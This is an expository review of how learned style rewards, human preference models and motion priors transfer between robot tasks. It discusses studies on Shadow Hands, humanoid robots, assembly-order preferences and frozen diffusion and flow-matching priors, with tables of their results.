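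A style can fail to transfer even if people want the same thing in every task, because a reward learned from one task can mix the style with details of that task. When the demonstrations came from one task with five targets, new robots trained with the learned reward reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed on new targets in that task, but 20 to 50% on other tasks. With demonstrations from six tasks, a new robot completed an unseen task in 98.9% of attempts and averaged 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a demonstrator and 0.32 for a robot trained without a style reward.

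In theory, preferences can determine a reward more fully than demonstrations can. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, examined what unlimited data of each kind could reveal about a reward that depends on the state before an action, the action and the state that follows. A reward that fits demonstrations perfectly in one environment can take almost any value in another, wherever actions have different effects there. But if people compared all possible short clips, and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, those choices would determine the reward for everything that could happen in the training environment.

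Real comparisons are far from this ideal. Ding and colleagues' viewers saw a limited number of videos and always compared two from the same task. Even perfect data would leave the reward unknown for events that were impossible in training but become possible in a new task. Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations in two environments determine the reward up to a constant. It also gives an example where the demonstrators are only nearly optimal and the learned reward works badly in a third environment, so two environments may not be enough when the data are imperfect.

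### What the prior should be allowed to see

Designers can also influence transfer by choosing what information the style prior receives. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, trained a policy together with a prior that received only part of the policy's input. A prior given all the information could copy the policy, so withholding the goal makes the prior learn the average behaviour across goals instead.

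In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot walked to a series of targets, and its prior received information only about the robot's own body. The prior had learned to walk, so the KL divergence between policy and prior was low while the robot walked between targets. It rose sharply near each target, where the robot had to stop and turn.

The researchers then reused priors on a new task, in which the robot had to move a box to one target and go to another. A prior from the walking task made learning faster than no prior did. A prior from a task with a box worked better, especially when it was also given the box's position. These priors came from policies trained on task rewards, so they contained useful habits of movement rather than styles that people had chosen. A year later, Tirumala and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extended the method to priors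 with several levels, which can separate basic movements from goals.

Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that giving a prior more inputs can only increase the difference between the inputs it receives in training and in a new task, measured by KL divergence. But they also proved that more inputs allow the prior to match more closely, on average, the policies it learns from.

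For example, suppose 80% of the objects in training are light and 20% are heavy, and a new task reverses these proportions. If the prior takes weight as an input, this change alone gives a KL divergence of 0.83. Without that input, the divergence is zero if everything else stays the same, but the prior can't learn to lift heavy objects more slowly. The first theorem concerns only the inputs, so it doesn't prove that the prior with the weight input will behave worse. That prior may do better if it has learned the right rule for heavy objects.

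Salter and colleagues therefore let their system learn how much weight the prior should give each input, and penalised it for spreading that weight widely. In their simulations of corridor mazes and block stacking, this worked better than earlier methods in which the designer chose the inputs.

For a style score, there is an exact condition under which hiding the task does no harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that a preference model can ignore the type of task if the true score has the form

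r = f(style) + g(task)

The term g(task) cancels out when people compare two answers to the same task. The paper predicts that this condition will hold only rarely and gives conciseness as an example of where it fails. People want both summaries and stories to be neither too short nor too long, but the best length for a summary is shorter. A score that can't distinguish summaries from stories has to compromise between their best lengths.

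Sometimes a style prior needs only one fact about each task to serve several tasks. Suppose people prefer the carrying robot to move 10% slower than the best speed for the task, rather than at 0.3 m/s everywhere. The style prior then needs v_task as an input, and it favours 0.36 m/s in the first task and 1.08 m/s in the second. With α = 0.5, the task loss in the second falls from 0.09 to 0.0016. The style is now relative to the task, like a person's vigour. However, choices from the first task alone would fit "10% slower" and "always 0.36 m/s" equally well, so the designers would need training tasks with different best speeds to learn the rule.

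Which inputs a preference model should leave out depends on what people are judging. Tien and colleagues also trained a robot arm to reach a target, with a true reward that depended on the hand's distance from the target and the size of the motor commands. Removing joint angles and speeds from the preference model's inputs greatly improved the robot's performance. Ding and colleagues did almost the reverse, keeping joint positions and leaving out the object and the goal, because their viewers were judging how human the movement looked. That choice keeps irrelevant details of the task from affecting the score, but it also means the score can't reflect that a human-like hand moves differently when it holds something fragile.

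## Do preferences learned on some robot tasks apply to others?

Ding and colleagues ran an early test with the robot hands that finished a throw with twisted fingers. They trained one preference model on many tasks, then used its scores to retrain the hands on tasks that the viewers had never judged. If human-likeness is the same in every task, as they assumed, the scores should work on the new tasks too.

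### Training one score on 17 tasks

The robots were simulated Shadow Hands, each with five fingers and 24 joints, 20 of them driven independently. Nearly all of the 20 tasks needed two hands. The tasks included throwing and catching objects, opening doors and twisting the cap off a bottle. The researchers dropped three tasks, involving a cup, a kettle and a door, because the robots had too much trouble completing them.

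In each of four training rounds, the researchers trained ten policies for every task and rewarded them for acting differently from one another, because policies trained separately tend to move in much the same way. This variety matters because viewers can choose a human-like movement only if some policy produces one. No policy swung the cup in a human-like way, so the model could learn little from the comparisons on that task.

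Five people then compared 1,000 pairs of videos in each round, taking 10 to 20 seconds per pair. They judged whole videos, but the preference model scores windows of eight frames, about a third of a second. Every window of the preferred video counted as a preferred movement, so 1,000 judgements produced 100,000 to 200,000 training examples. These examples are less informative than the same number of separate judgements would be. If people reject a video because the hand's fingers twist at the end of a throw, the faultless windows before the throw also count as worse movements.

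For each frame, the model receives 24 joint positions and 20 motor commands, so an eight-frame window contains 352 numbers. It scores each hand separately, and its input excludes how the hand as a whole moves through space, because the researchers assumed that human-likeness depends mostly on how the fingers move relative to each other. The same score can therefore apply to any task that uses this hand. However, it can't detect when the whole hand moves unnaturally, such as by lunging at a door handle, if the fingers move naturally.

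### Results on the new tasks

After the fourth round, Ding and colleagues used the score to tune policies for four new tasks. The same five people compared the tuned policies with the original ones, which had learned from the task reward alone. Each row of the table is based on 500 comparisons.

| Tasks | Preferred the tuned policy | Preferred the original | Not sure | Success rate, original → tuned |
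|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, after one round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | – |
| Training tasks, after four rounds | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| New tasks, after four rounds | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 0.48 → 0.47 |

On the new tasks, the tuned policies won about 125 comparisons and lost 65. If the judgements were independent, chance would almost never produce a difference this large. Chance could easily explain the small lead after the first round, though.

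The tuned policies led by 22 percentage points on the training tasks and 12 on the new ones, so only about half of the improvement seems to have transferred. However, the new tasks were variants of training tasks, with a different object or a different goal for the movement, so the next table compares each one with the training task it most resembles.

| New task | Tuned v original preferred | Success rate, original → tuned | Closest training task | Tuned v original preferred |
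|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a pen, hands side by side | 32.7% v 8.6% | 0.51 → 0.52 | Catching, hands side by side | 33.3% v 7.4% |
| Catching a pen thrown underarm | 21.9% v 13.4% | 0.67 → 0.70 | Catching underarm | 17.8% v 10.7% |
| Exchanging two balls, hands side by side | 25.0% v 14.8% | 0 → 0 | Exchanging two balls underarm | 26.9% v 23.0% |
| Grasping and placing an egg | 20.9% v 14.7% | 0.74 → 0.65 | Grasping and placing | 25.8% v 29.0% |

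The average lead was 12 points on the new tasks and 8 points on the training tasks most like them, so there is no sign that the score worked less well on the new tasks. The lead across all 17 training tasks was larger because the score helped much more on some of the other training tasks. When the hands pulled the cap off a pen, for example, the judges preferred the tuned policy in 74% of comparisons and never preferred the original. The success rate on that task also rose, from 0.66 to 0.78. The figures for single training tasks are imprecise because each rests on only about 30 comparisons.

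This is good evidence that the score transfers to close variants. It says little about tasks that resemble none of the 17.

After four rounds, grasping and placing was the only training task on which the judges preferred the original policy more often than the tuned one. The percentages are consistent with 31 comparisons, of which the original won nine and the tuned policy eight, a difference of one judgement. The drop in success rate from 0.82 to 0.61 is more worrying, especially as success also fell on the version with the egg. However, results varied so much between training runs that neither drop is conclusive by itself.

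The average success rates also need careful interpretation. About two-fifths of the fall on the training tasks came from the only one-handed task, where success dropped from 0.98 to 0.40. The standard deviation given for the 0.98 is 0.94, which is impossible for a rate between 0 and 1, so the entry may contain an error. On the other training tasks, average success fell from 0.53 to 0.48. The small average loss on the new tasks includes the exchange of two balls, where success was already zero and couldn't fall.

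Using the same people as viewers and judges is a reasonable way to test whether their own idea of human-likeness transfers, but it can't show whether anyone else would agree with them. The five people sometimes disagreed with one another. The many "not sure" answers are partly due to the instructions, which told people to choose only when they saw a clear difference. Even so, they saw a clear difference in fewer than two in five comparisons on the new tasks.

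### Effort alone did not produce a human-like hand

Ding and colleagues argued that human-likeness approximates general principles such as saving energy. If so, a designer might penalise effort directly instead of asking viewers for their preferences. The researchers tried this on four training tasks by subtracting a penalty for joint torque and energy use from the task reward. The average success rate was 0.71 for the original policies, 0.69 for those tuned with the preference score and 0.45 for those with the penalties.

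The penalties made the hands stiff. In the bottle-cap task, the fingers stayed almost straight and the robot never twisted the cap off. In one of the catching tasks, the fingers still twisted around each other. So the preference model had learned something that these penalties did not capture. Different weights on torque and energy might have worked better, but someone would have to find them for each task, which a universal score is supposed to make unnecessary.

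The researchers also tried the usual objective for language models, which combines a KL penalty with the preference score as the only reward. The hands got high scores but stopped doing their tasks. The score covered only how the fingers moved, and the KL penalty was not enough to preserve task performance.

Finally, the researchers ran policies on a real Shadow Hand attached to a robot arm. The tuned policies moved more smoothly and did better at uncapping a pen and pushing a cube to a target. The paper shows only two attempts per task for each condition, and the researchers caution that tuning won't improve task performance in general.

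### Do people want the same style in every task?

The viewers of the robot hands judged which one looked more human, not which one they would want in their kitchen. A robot might look human-like in the same way in every task even though people want it to behave differently in each.

Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for Learning from Demonstration*, studied what people want from a robot arm that does household jobs. A person demonstrated a job, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The robot then produced its own versions of the movement, and the person's responses showed which they preferred. In a first study, 10 people chose from a limited set of options. In the main study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore a wider range for several jobs.

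The options in the first study came from a Pareto front, the set of movements that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose the objectives are smoothness and closeness to the demonstration. If movement A is smoother than B and just as close, B is not on the front, so there is no reason to offer it. If A is smoother but B is closer, both are on the front, and a person's choice between them shows which objective matters more to them.

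When people moved on to another task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse the preference it had learned from the previous task. According to ELSP, the journal's publisher, people's preferences differed between tasks, most of all in how smooth they wanted the movement to be. Preferences also differed between people. People did not generally prefer human-like motion, and they wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations.

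This is a problem for anyone who uses human-likeness as a substitute for what people want. But a demonstration may not be typical of human movement, since people may move more awkwardly than usual when showing a task to an unfamiliar robot. People who want the robot to move more smoothly than they did in their demonstration might be satisfied if it moved as smoothly as a person does in an ordinary reach.

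Despite these differences, Hertel and colleagues also describe a general wish for smooth movement. Both findings can be true if people want smooth movement in every job, but more of it in some jobs than in others. In an invented example, people demonstrate both jobs with a smoothness of 4 out of 10, but want 9 for the dish and 7 for the door. A robot that applies the dish preference to the door is off by 2, while one that copies the demonstration is off by 3. So a preference can be worth reusing as a first guess even when it differs between tasks.

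The weight to give that guess depends on how much preferences differ between tasks, as in the earlier formula for pooling judgements. A study with 20 people, short jobs and one type of robot can show that these differences exist, but only roughly how large they are.

### Preferences about effort

A preference might transfer better if it concerns something that different tasks have in common. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues tested this in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021), using the order in which people assemble parts. Some people like to do the hard steps first, while others leave them until last. A robot could use a person's preference to fetch the right tool in advance.

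Nineteen graduate students did a short practice assembly with six steps and built a model aeroplane with 17 steps. They also rated how much physical and mental effort each action took. The researchers then described every action by six features. Two of these recorded whether the action used the same part or the same tool as the one before. The other four combined effort with timing:

early effort = (1 − ψ) · ε

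late effort = ψ · ε

Here ψ is the fraction of the task already completed and ε is the effort of the action, with separate features for physical and mental effort. Suppose an easy action has an effort of 1 and a hard one has an effort of 5, and one comes at the start (ψ = 0) and the other at the end (ψ = 1). The total late effort is 0 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 5 if the hard action comes last, and 1 if it comes first. Someone with a large weight on late effort will leave the hard action until last, whether it involves a long bolt or a propeller.

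The style prior here is the set of weights on the six features. The researchers learned these weights from demonstrations, not comparisons, by looking for weights that explained the order of actions each person chose in the practice task. They then used the same weights to predict that person's next action at every step of the aeroplane task, without any data from the person's work on that task.

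The predictions were right 86.6% of the time. Picking at random from the possible actions was right 54.3% of the time, and using the six features with random weights was right 82.8% of the time. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the features and from the limits on the order of assembly. Knowing the individual's preferences added less than four percentage points, or about 12 correct predictions out of 323.

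Nearly five of those 12 came from the first step. People could start the aeroplane in three ways, and the transferred weights predicted the right one for 11 of the 19 people, compared with about six expected from random weights. Later steps offered fewer actions, so preferences had less influence on what people did. An average over a whole task can therefore understate how well a preference transfers if most steps leave little choice.

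Nemlekar and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, a person left the actions with high physical effort until last in both tasks. In the practice task, the last few actions also happened to need more mental effort than the first few, so the method learned a preference for late mental effort as well. That preference didn't hold for the aeroplane, and two of the 17 predictions were wrong. This is the same problem as the robot with the full cup, where speed and spills always went together.

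In the other failure, one person usually did the mentally demanding actions early but left a propeller part until the end, apparently because the propellers might have broken during the remaining work. Nothing in the practice task was fragile, so no amount of practice data could have revealed this preference. The weights were right about effort but did not account for fragility.

### One style expressed in different movements

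People often describe a style in terms more general than speed or smoothness. Defensive driving, for example, covers actions as different as braking early at a red light and keeping a long distance from other cars. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) proposes that many styles are shared across tasks in this way, and that a robot can learn a map of them. A user then clicks one point on the map to set the style for every task.

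The system learns from demonstrations of several tasks performed in different styles. One network, the task encoder, converts each demonstration into a label for the task. A second, the style encoder, converts the demonstration into a point on the map, with coordinates between −1 and 1. A third, the decoder, reconstructs the original movement from the label and the point. Training reduces the squared difference between the movement and its reconstruction.

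This alone doesn't guarantee that a point means the same thing in different tasks. The point that produces defensive braking could produce aggressive overtaking. To prevent this, people label some demonstrations from different tasks as similar in style, for example braking late and driving close behind another car. Training places demonstrations with the same label near each other on the map. If the labelled examples are extremes, such as very defensive and very aggressive driving, they end up in the corners, and users can choose any style in between.

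In two user studies, one with a robot arm and one with simulated driving, people found setting a style once easier than the alternatives and described it as more consistent. Their preference for it grew with practice. The results suggest that people can recognise a common style in different movements and find it useful to set that style once.

They don't show that the robot can work out how to be defensive in a task it has never seen. The decoder produces styles only for the tasks in its dataset, and the task encoder has no label for any other. People also supplied part of the consistency by deciding that braking late and driving close behind another car belong together.

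### Describing preferences in words

Language can also connect tasks, because people can ask for care or speed in almost any of them. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people compare two robot movements on several qualities, which they could name themselves. Someone might judge one movement faster but the other more careful, which a single overall choice would not show.

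The preference model takes a movement and the name of a quality, and scores the movement on each quality separately. Because the name is ordinary text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as related. Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method performed 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success or a single overall preference.

The qualities that mattered varied with the task: speed and alignment for folding shorts, smooth use of the spatula for serving toast, and formality and care for setting a table. This is a reason to doubt that one overall score would work for all of these tasks, although a score for each quality might still be reusable.

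Torne and colleagues also tested new combinations of behaviours. In one simulation, the training data contained fast movements to a left peg and slow movements to a right peg, and the robot had to move quickly to the right peg. They report that their policies could combine behaviours in ways absent from the data. However, transferring speed from one peg to another is a much smaller step than going from folding shorts to setting a table.

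The benchmark *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger changes, using 312 simulated tasks in which a robot may have to follow a stated preference as well as reach its goal. A robot asked to put a mug on a table might also have to avoid part of the table, turn the handle outwards, or notice that the user likes to protect surfaces and choose a coaster. The benchmark measures task success and preference separately, to show whether a robot has completed a task without following the preference.

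When tested without extra training, vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, struggled to follow the preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations taught them to do this, but they still had difficulty applying the preferences to other tasks and room layouts. A model given the same written preference in a new task can therefore still fail to follow it.

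Training the models on additional demonstrations that reflected no preference helped them keep doing ordinary tasks, but could weaken what they learned about preferred ways of moving. This conflict resembles the one between style and task reward in the robot hands, although these models learned from demonstrations rather than from people's comparisons.

Other designers make the preference depend on the situation from the start. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a mobile robot stores users' feedback as rules. It combines the rules with information about its surroundings to calculate a weight for each of its objectives, and a previously trained policy acts on these weights. When the situation changes, the robot can change how it behaves without learning a new policy.

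### Adjusting a score with few comparisons

If people want something slightly different in each task, a designer could start with a shared preference model and correct it with a few new judgements. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong if the designer continues training the whole model on those judgements.

Researchers started with a simulated robot that could close a drawer and a preference model that scored this highly. They then retrained the model on 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. The new model gave high scores only to a small range of situations on the right-hand side. A robot trained with it avoided the left, as intended, but might push against the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting, meaning that the model forgets the task as it learns the new style.

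Their solution leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. For one layer of the network, with input c, the output changes from W·c to

W·c + B·A·c

where W contains the original weights and A and B are two thin matrices. If the layer has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W contains 65,536 numbers. With the researchers' setting of 16 for the inner dimension, A and B contain only 8,192 between them, so the new comparisons can't change the score as freely. B starts at zero, which means that the corrected model initially gives exactly the same scores as the original.

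The table shows some of their simulated results, averaged over five training runs. Higher scores are better, so a style score of −18 is better than −94.

| Task | Comparisons | Task score: full retraining | Task score: small correction | Style score: full retraining | Style score: small correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 200 | 2,971 | 3,576 | −18 | −94 |
| Closing a drawer | 400 | 3,412 | 4,622 | −10.65 | −3.87 |
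| Pressing a button | 200 | 210 | 1,044 | −22 | −13 |
| Walking | 100 | 333 | 686 | 864 | 917 |
| Running | 20 | 210 | 429 | −56 | −92 |

The small correction preserved more of the task score in every row, although its advantage with 200 drawer comparisons is uncertain because the runs varied. Its style score was worse in two rows, including the one with 20 comparisons. A correction that can't change the behaviour much protects what the robot already does, but it may learn less of the new style.

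A real four-legged robot had to follow a person in a new style, staying on one side of them. It completed the task in 65% of 20 attempts with the small correction and in 10% with full retraining. With another method, which generates additional training data, it completed the task in 75% of attempts but nearly collided with something in 40%, compared with 10% with the small correction.

Formulas generated the comparisons in all these experiments, and about 10% of those in the simulations were deliberately wrong. In the real-world tasks, Marta and colleagues saw no difference when they answered the questions themselves, but other people may be less consistent than the formulas or the researchers.

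The experiments also changed the style of a task that the preference model already covered. On a new task, the frozen weights would have to score unfamiliar situations, and a few comparisons would have to correct both the style and any mistakes about the task. Marta and colleagues warn that small corrections may not be enough when a model has to change a lot. They cite earlier work by Hejna and Sadigh, who prepare for new tasks by first training the preference model on many tasks and then fine-tuning it on a similar one.

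## Can a motion prior be frozen and reused for new tasks?

A small correction to a preference model helps only if the original score still works on the new task. Researchers who train humanoid robots and animated characters have tested this kind of reuse directly with motion priors, which are style scores learned from recordings of people moving rather than from people's preferences. A motion prior therefore gives high scores to movements that are common in the recordings, whether or not anyone likes them. But it has the same role in training as the preference score for robot hands, so if freezing a motion prior lets a policy exploit its mistakes, a preference model can have the same problem.

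### A discriminator trained alongside the policy

Peng and colleagues introduced adversarial motion priors in 2021. Their style reward comes from a discriminator, a network that receives two consecutive moments of movement and learns to output 1 for recordings and −1 for the simulated character. Training repeats four steps:

1. The character attempts its task with the current policy.
2. The discriminator gives each movement a score D, and the style reward is 1 − (D − 1)²/4, or zero if that is negative. A score of −1 therefore earns nothing, 0 earns 0.75 and 1 earns the full reward of 1.
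3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more task and style reward.
4. The discriminator trains on a new mixture of recordings and the character's movements, so it learns to detect whatever still distinguishes the two.

The discriminator's inputs contain nothing about the task, so Peng and colleagues expected it to be reusable in principle. They didn't test this, and trained a new discriminator for every policy. They also warned that the discriminator learns partly from a policy being trained on one task, which might make it specific to that task.

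The recordings used to train a prior also limit how well a character can perform a task. When a character had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s, a prior learned from walking, jogging and running gave an average task score of 0.90 out of 1. When the recordings contained only walking, the character never ran, and the score fell to 0.46. When they contained only running, the character couldn't match the slow speeds and scored 0.63.

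### Priors trained in advance

*SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from recorded movements. The model trains on the recordings before any policy exists and then stays frozen. To score a movement, SMP adds random noise to ten frames, and the model estimates that noise. The smaller the error, the higher the reward.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the knee is at 20 degrees at a certain moment in every recording. The character's knee is at 30 degrees, and the computer adds 3 degrees of noise, which makes 33. A model trained only on these recordings estimates the noise as 13 degrees, which is 10 too high. If the character's knee had been at 20 degrees, the total would have been 23 and the model would have estimated the noise correctly.

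Heavy noise hides most of the difference between a clumsy movement and a recorded one, so the model can give useful guidance even when the character is moving badly, while light noise preserves the details needed for fine corrections. Mu and colleagues therefore average the squared errors at three fixed noise levels. The reward is exp(−w × average error), where w sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. When they used a single random noise level instead, characters learning a backflip tended to stand still or fall backwards.

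The flow-matching motion prior, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses a frozen model trained on recordings. Its model learns how to change pure noise into human movement along a path from τ = 0 (noise) to τ = 1 (movement). The reward comes from a projection, which finds a more human-like version of what the robot is already doing:

1. The computer takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, x, and blends it with noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τx.
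2. The model moves this blend along the path to τ = 1 in four steps. The result, x̂, is the reference movement.
3. The reward is exp(−κ · e/ē), where e is the average squared difference between x and x̂, ē is the typical size of that difference, and κ sets how strict the reward is.

A higher τ keeps more of the robot's own movement. For example, a joint angle might be scaled so that the recordings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the robot's angle is 4 and the noise happens to be 0, a perfect model would project it to 3.9 with τ = 0.8, 2.8 with τ = 0.5 and 1.0 with τ = 0.2. A more typical angle of 0.5 would move only to 0.35 with τ = 0.5.

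### Moving a frozen prior to another task

Cheng and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 driven joints. The robot had to reach a goal in one task and follow commands for speed, direction of travel and facing direction in the other. For each generative method, they used a single frozen prior for both tasks. For the adversarial method, they froze the discriminator trained on one task and used it to train a new policy on the other.

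They measured human-likeness with the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of movements by fitting a bell curve to the features of each. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If recorded knee angles have a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, and the robot's have a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 3, the distance is (26 − 20)² + (5 − 3)² = 36 + 4 = 40. Cheng and colleagues divide this distance by the distance between two separate sets of human recordings. A value of 1 means the robot differs from people only as much as the two sets differ from each other, and lower values mean the robot's movement is closer to human movement.

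| Source of the style reward | Reaching a goal | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
| Discriminator trained with each policy | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Frozen discriminator from the other task | 316 | 253 |
| Frozen score-matching prior | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Frozen flow-matching prior | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The frozen generative priors did nearly as well as a discriminator trained specifically for the task, but the frozen discriminator did not help. Its scores were worse than those with no prior, though they varied so much across three training runs that the difference may be due to chance. The robots completed the tasks about equally well in every row.

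This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because both tasks involve moving around and every prior was trained on the same recording of running. The distance is also measured only on individual poses, so it wouldn't detect unnatural transitions between human-like poses.

Mu and colleagues tried a bigger change of task. They trained one prior on recordings of running and used it for steering, reaching a location and dodging a ball that arrived in less than half a second. In the dodging task, characters scored 0.73 out of 1 with the frozen prior and 0.28 with no prior. The characters learned to jump and dodge, although the recordings showed neither. A prior can help with a task far from its recordings, at least when the new movement can develop from the old ones. But the score only measures success at dodging, and the evidence that the dodging looked human comes only from videos.

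### Why a frozen discriminator fails

A discriminator learns only to separate the recordings from the movements of the policy it trains with. Suppose people bend a knee by 20 degrees at some point in a stride and the policy, late in training, still bends it by 24. The discriminator can separate the two by giving smaller angles higher scores. If the policy then overshot to 10 degrees, the next round of training would correct this rule. A frozen discriminator keeps the rule, so a new policy can earn the highest score with a knee that hardly bends.

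Changing the policy is enough to cause the failure, even if the task stays the same. Mu and colleagues showed this with 12 styles of moving, including a zombie walk and an "aeroplane" with outstretched arms. They froze each discriminator, trained a new policy on the same task, and used a separate classifier to check the style. The average style accuracy was 96% with discriminators that kept training and 21% with frozen ones. With the frozen aeroplane discriminator, the character did the task as well as before but never showed the style. The discriminators also became worse at telling the characters' movements from recorded ones as training continued, which suggests that the policies were exploiting the discriminators' errors.

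A single score-matching prior, trained on 100 styles and then frozen, also averaged 96% when given the name of the style to reward. It was less reliable for skipping, at 65% compared with 98% for the discriminator that kept training.

Preference models resemble discriminators in this respect, because they too learn from contrasts between the movements in their training data. Ding and colleagues collected new comparisons in four rounds as their robot hands improved, which partly accomplished step 4 above. They froze the score for the new tasks, and it still helped, perhaps because those tasks were close variants and the policies started from versions that could already do them. A policy trained from scratch has more chances to find movements that no viewer has judged, as the feeding robot did when it moved the spoon behind the person's head.

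The generative priors are partly protected against this because they train on noisy versions of the recordings, which cover a much wider range of movements. Adding noise to a video would not show how viewers would judge the noisy version, so designers of a preference model would need to collect new comparisons or keep the policy close to familiar behaviour.

### Freezing the part that produces movement

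Instead of freezing a score, designers can freeze a model that produces actions. In *NaP-Control*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to turn random noise into natural actions for a simulated character. For each task, a second network learns by trial and error which noise to supply. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports a related method in which one frozen model helps a Unitree G1 follow a commanded speed, walk to a point and recover from falls.

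These models are priors in the other sense of the word, because they limit the available actions instead of adding a term to the reward. But Peng and colleagues found that a network controlling such a model can give it inputs unlike those it was trained on, and so produce unnatural movement. Behaviour can also be strange even when each action is natural. Chen and colleagues' characters could circle a target to keep their momentum instead of stopping, so the reward needed an extra penalty for moving fast near it.

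### Natural movement at the wrong time

A tennis robot can fail in a similar way by making a perfect swing before the ball arrives. Cheng and colleagues tested whether giving the prior information about the task prevents this. They trained the priors on 500 tennis strokes reconstructed from video. The conditioned versions also received the point where the racket should meet the ball, the direction of the return and the time left until contact. Every policy received the same commands and task reward, so they differed only in the prior.

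| Prior | Balls hit, task-blind | Balls hit, conditioned | Fréchet distance, task-blind | Fréchet distance, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3% | 59% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Score-matching | 2% | 80% | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| Flow-matching | 7% | 81% | 32.3 | 14.5 |

Without any prior, robots hit 8% of balls, with a Fréchet distance of 311. The task-blind priors therefore made movement much more human-like but did not help the robots play. The task-blind adversarial prior produced movement closer to the recordings than the conditioned flow-matching prior did, yet its robots hit only 3% of balls. So a high human-likeness score is weak evidence that a style suits a new task.

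The difference is so large partly because the reward for the swing applies only within about a tenth of a second of contact, so a robot that is still experimenting rarely earns it. In the meantime, a task-blind prior rewards any natural movement, whereas a conditioned prior favours a backswing as the ball approaches. The conditioned prior therefore affects more than style, because it provides guidance that the task reward lacks.

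The effect was smaller in box carrying, where the task reward gives guidance throughout. Robots put the box down at the goal in 43% of attempts with no prior, 55% with a task-blind prior and 83% with a prior conditioned on the positions of the box and the goal. The 43% is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points over three training runs, so the task-blind prior may not have helped. On average, the box ended up farther from the goal with the task-blind prior (0.71 metres) than with no prior (0.34 metres).

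Conditioning a prior on task information makes it harder to reuse, because the time until a racket meets a ball is irrelevant to a robot carrying a box. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate conditioned prior for each of these tasks, and the one prior they used for two tasks received no task information. Salter and colleagues analysed this trade-off between fit and transfer mathematically.

Even a frozen flow-matching prior needs some adjustment for each task. With τ = 0.8, most tennis policies settled on the forehand and rarely played a backhand when told to, because the projection kept whatever stroke the robot was already making. With τ = 0.2, the policies played the two strokes more evenly. For box carrying, however, Cheng and colleagues used 0.8. They also ended any box-carrying attempt when the robot's state left the range of the recordings, because the reference movement has no useful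 meaning there.

### Learning which recordings are relevant

Designers can sometimes decide by hand which movements suit a situation. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up after a fall and another, which also receives the commanded speed, for walking and running. A fixed rule switches between them based on the robot's state.

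In August 2026, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, proposed a method that learns the match instead. They distinguish plausible movement, which a person might make in some situation, from relevant movement, which suits the current one. Walking and sprinting are both plausible, but walking is more relevant to a target two steps away. Their method adds the following steps to ordinary training:

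1. One network converts the context c, such as the position of the target, into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a movement x. The relevance R(c, x) measures how similar the two lists are, from −1 to 1.
2. When the policy makes a movement that works out better than expected, training raises the relevance of that movement to that context.
3. Training also pulls every context towards the recordings as a group and away from the policy's own movements, because an inexperienced policy may not yet have tried the movements that would help most.
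4. Each recording receives a weight of exp(αR) divided by the average of exp(αR) over all the recordings, where α sets how selective the method is.
5. A small additional network learns from the weighted recordings and corrects the output of the original prior.

Suppose a third of the recordings show walking, a third running and a third turning. The target is far away, so running has a relevance of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. With α = 2, running counts for two-thirds of the total and the other two for a sixth each.

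Mo and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, using both adversarial and score-matching priors. The table shows average task scores over three training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Adversarial: original → context-aware | Score-matching: original → context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a location | 408 → 467 | 376 → 437 |
| Steering | 299 → 480 | 496 → 512 |
| Following a path | 184 → 302 | 252 → 268 |
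| Dodging a ball | 424 → 458 | 447 → 471 |
| Dribbling a ball | 319 → 456 | 458 → 466 |

Every score improved, by 8 to 64% with the adversarial prior and by 2 to 16% with the score-matching one. Although nobody had labelled the recordings, by the end of training on the location task the method gave most weight to long walks when the target was near and to fast runs when it was far.

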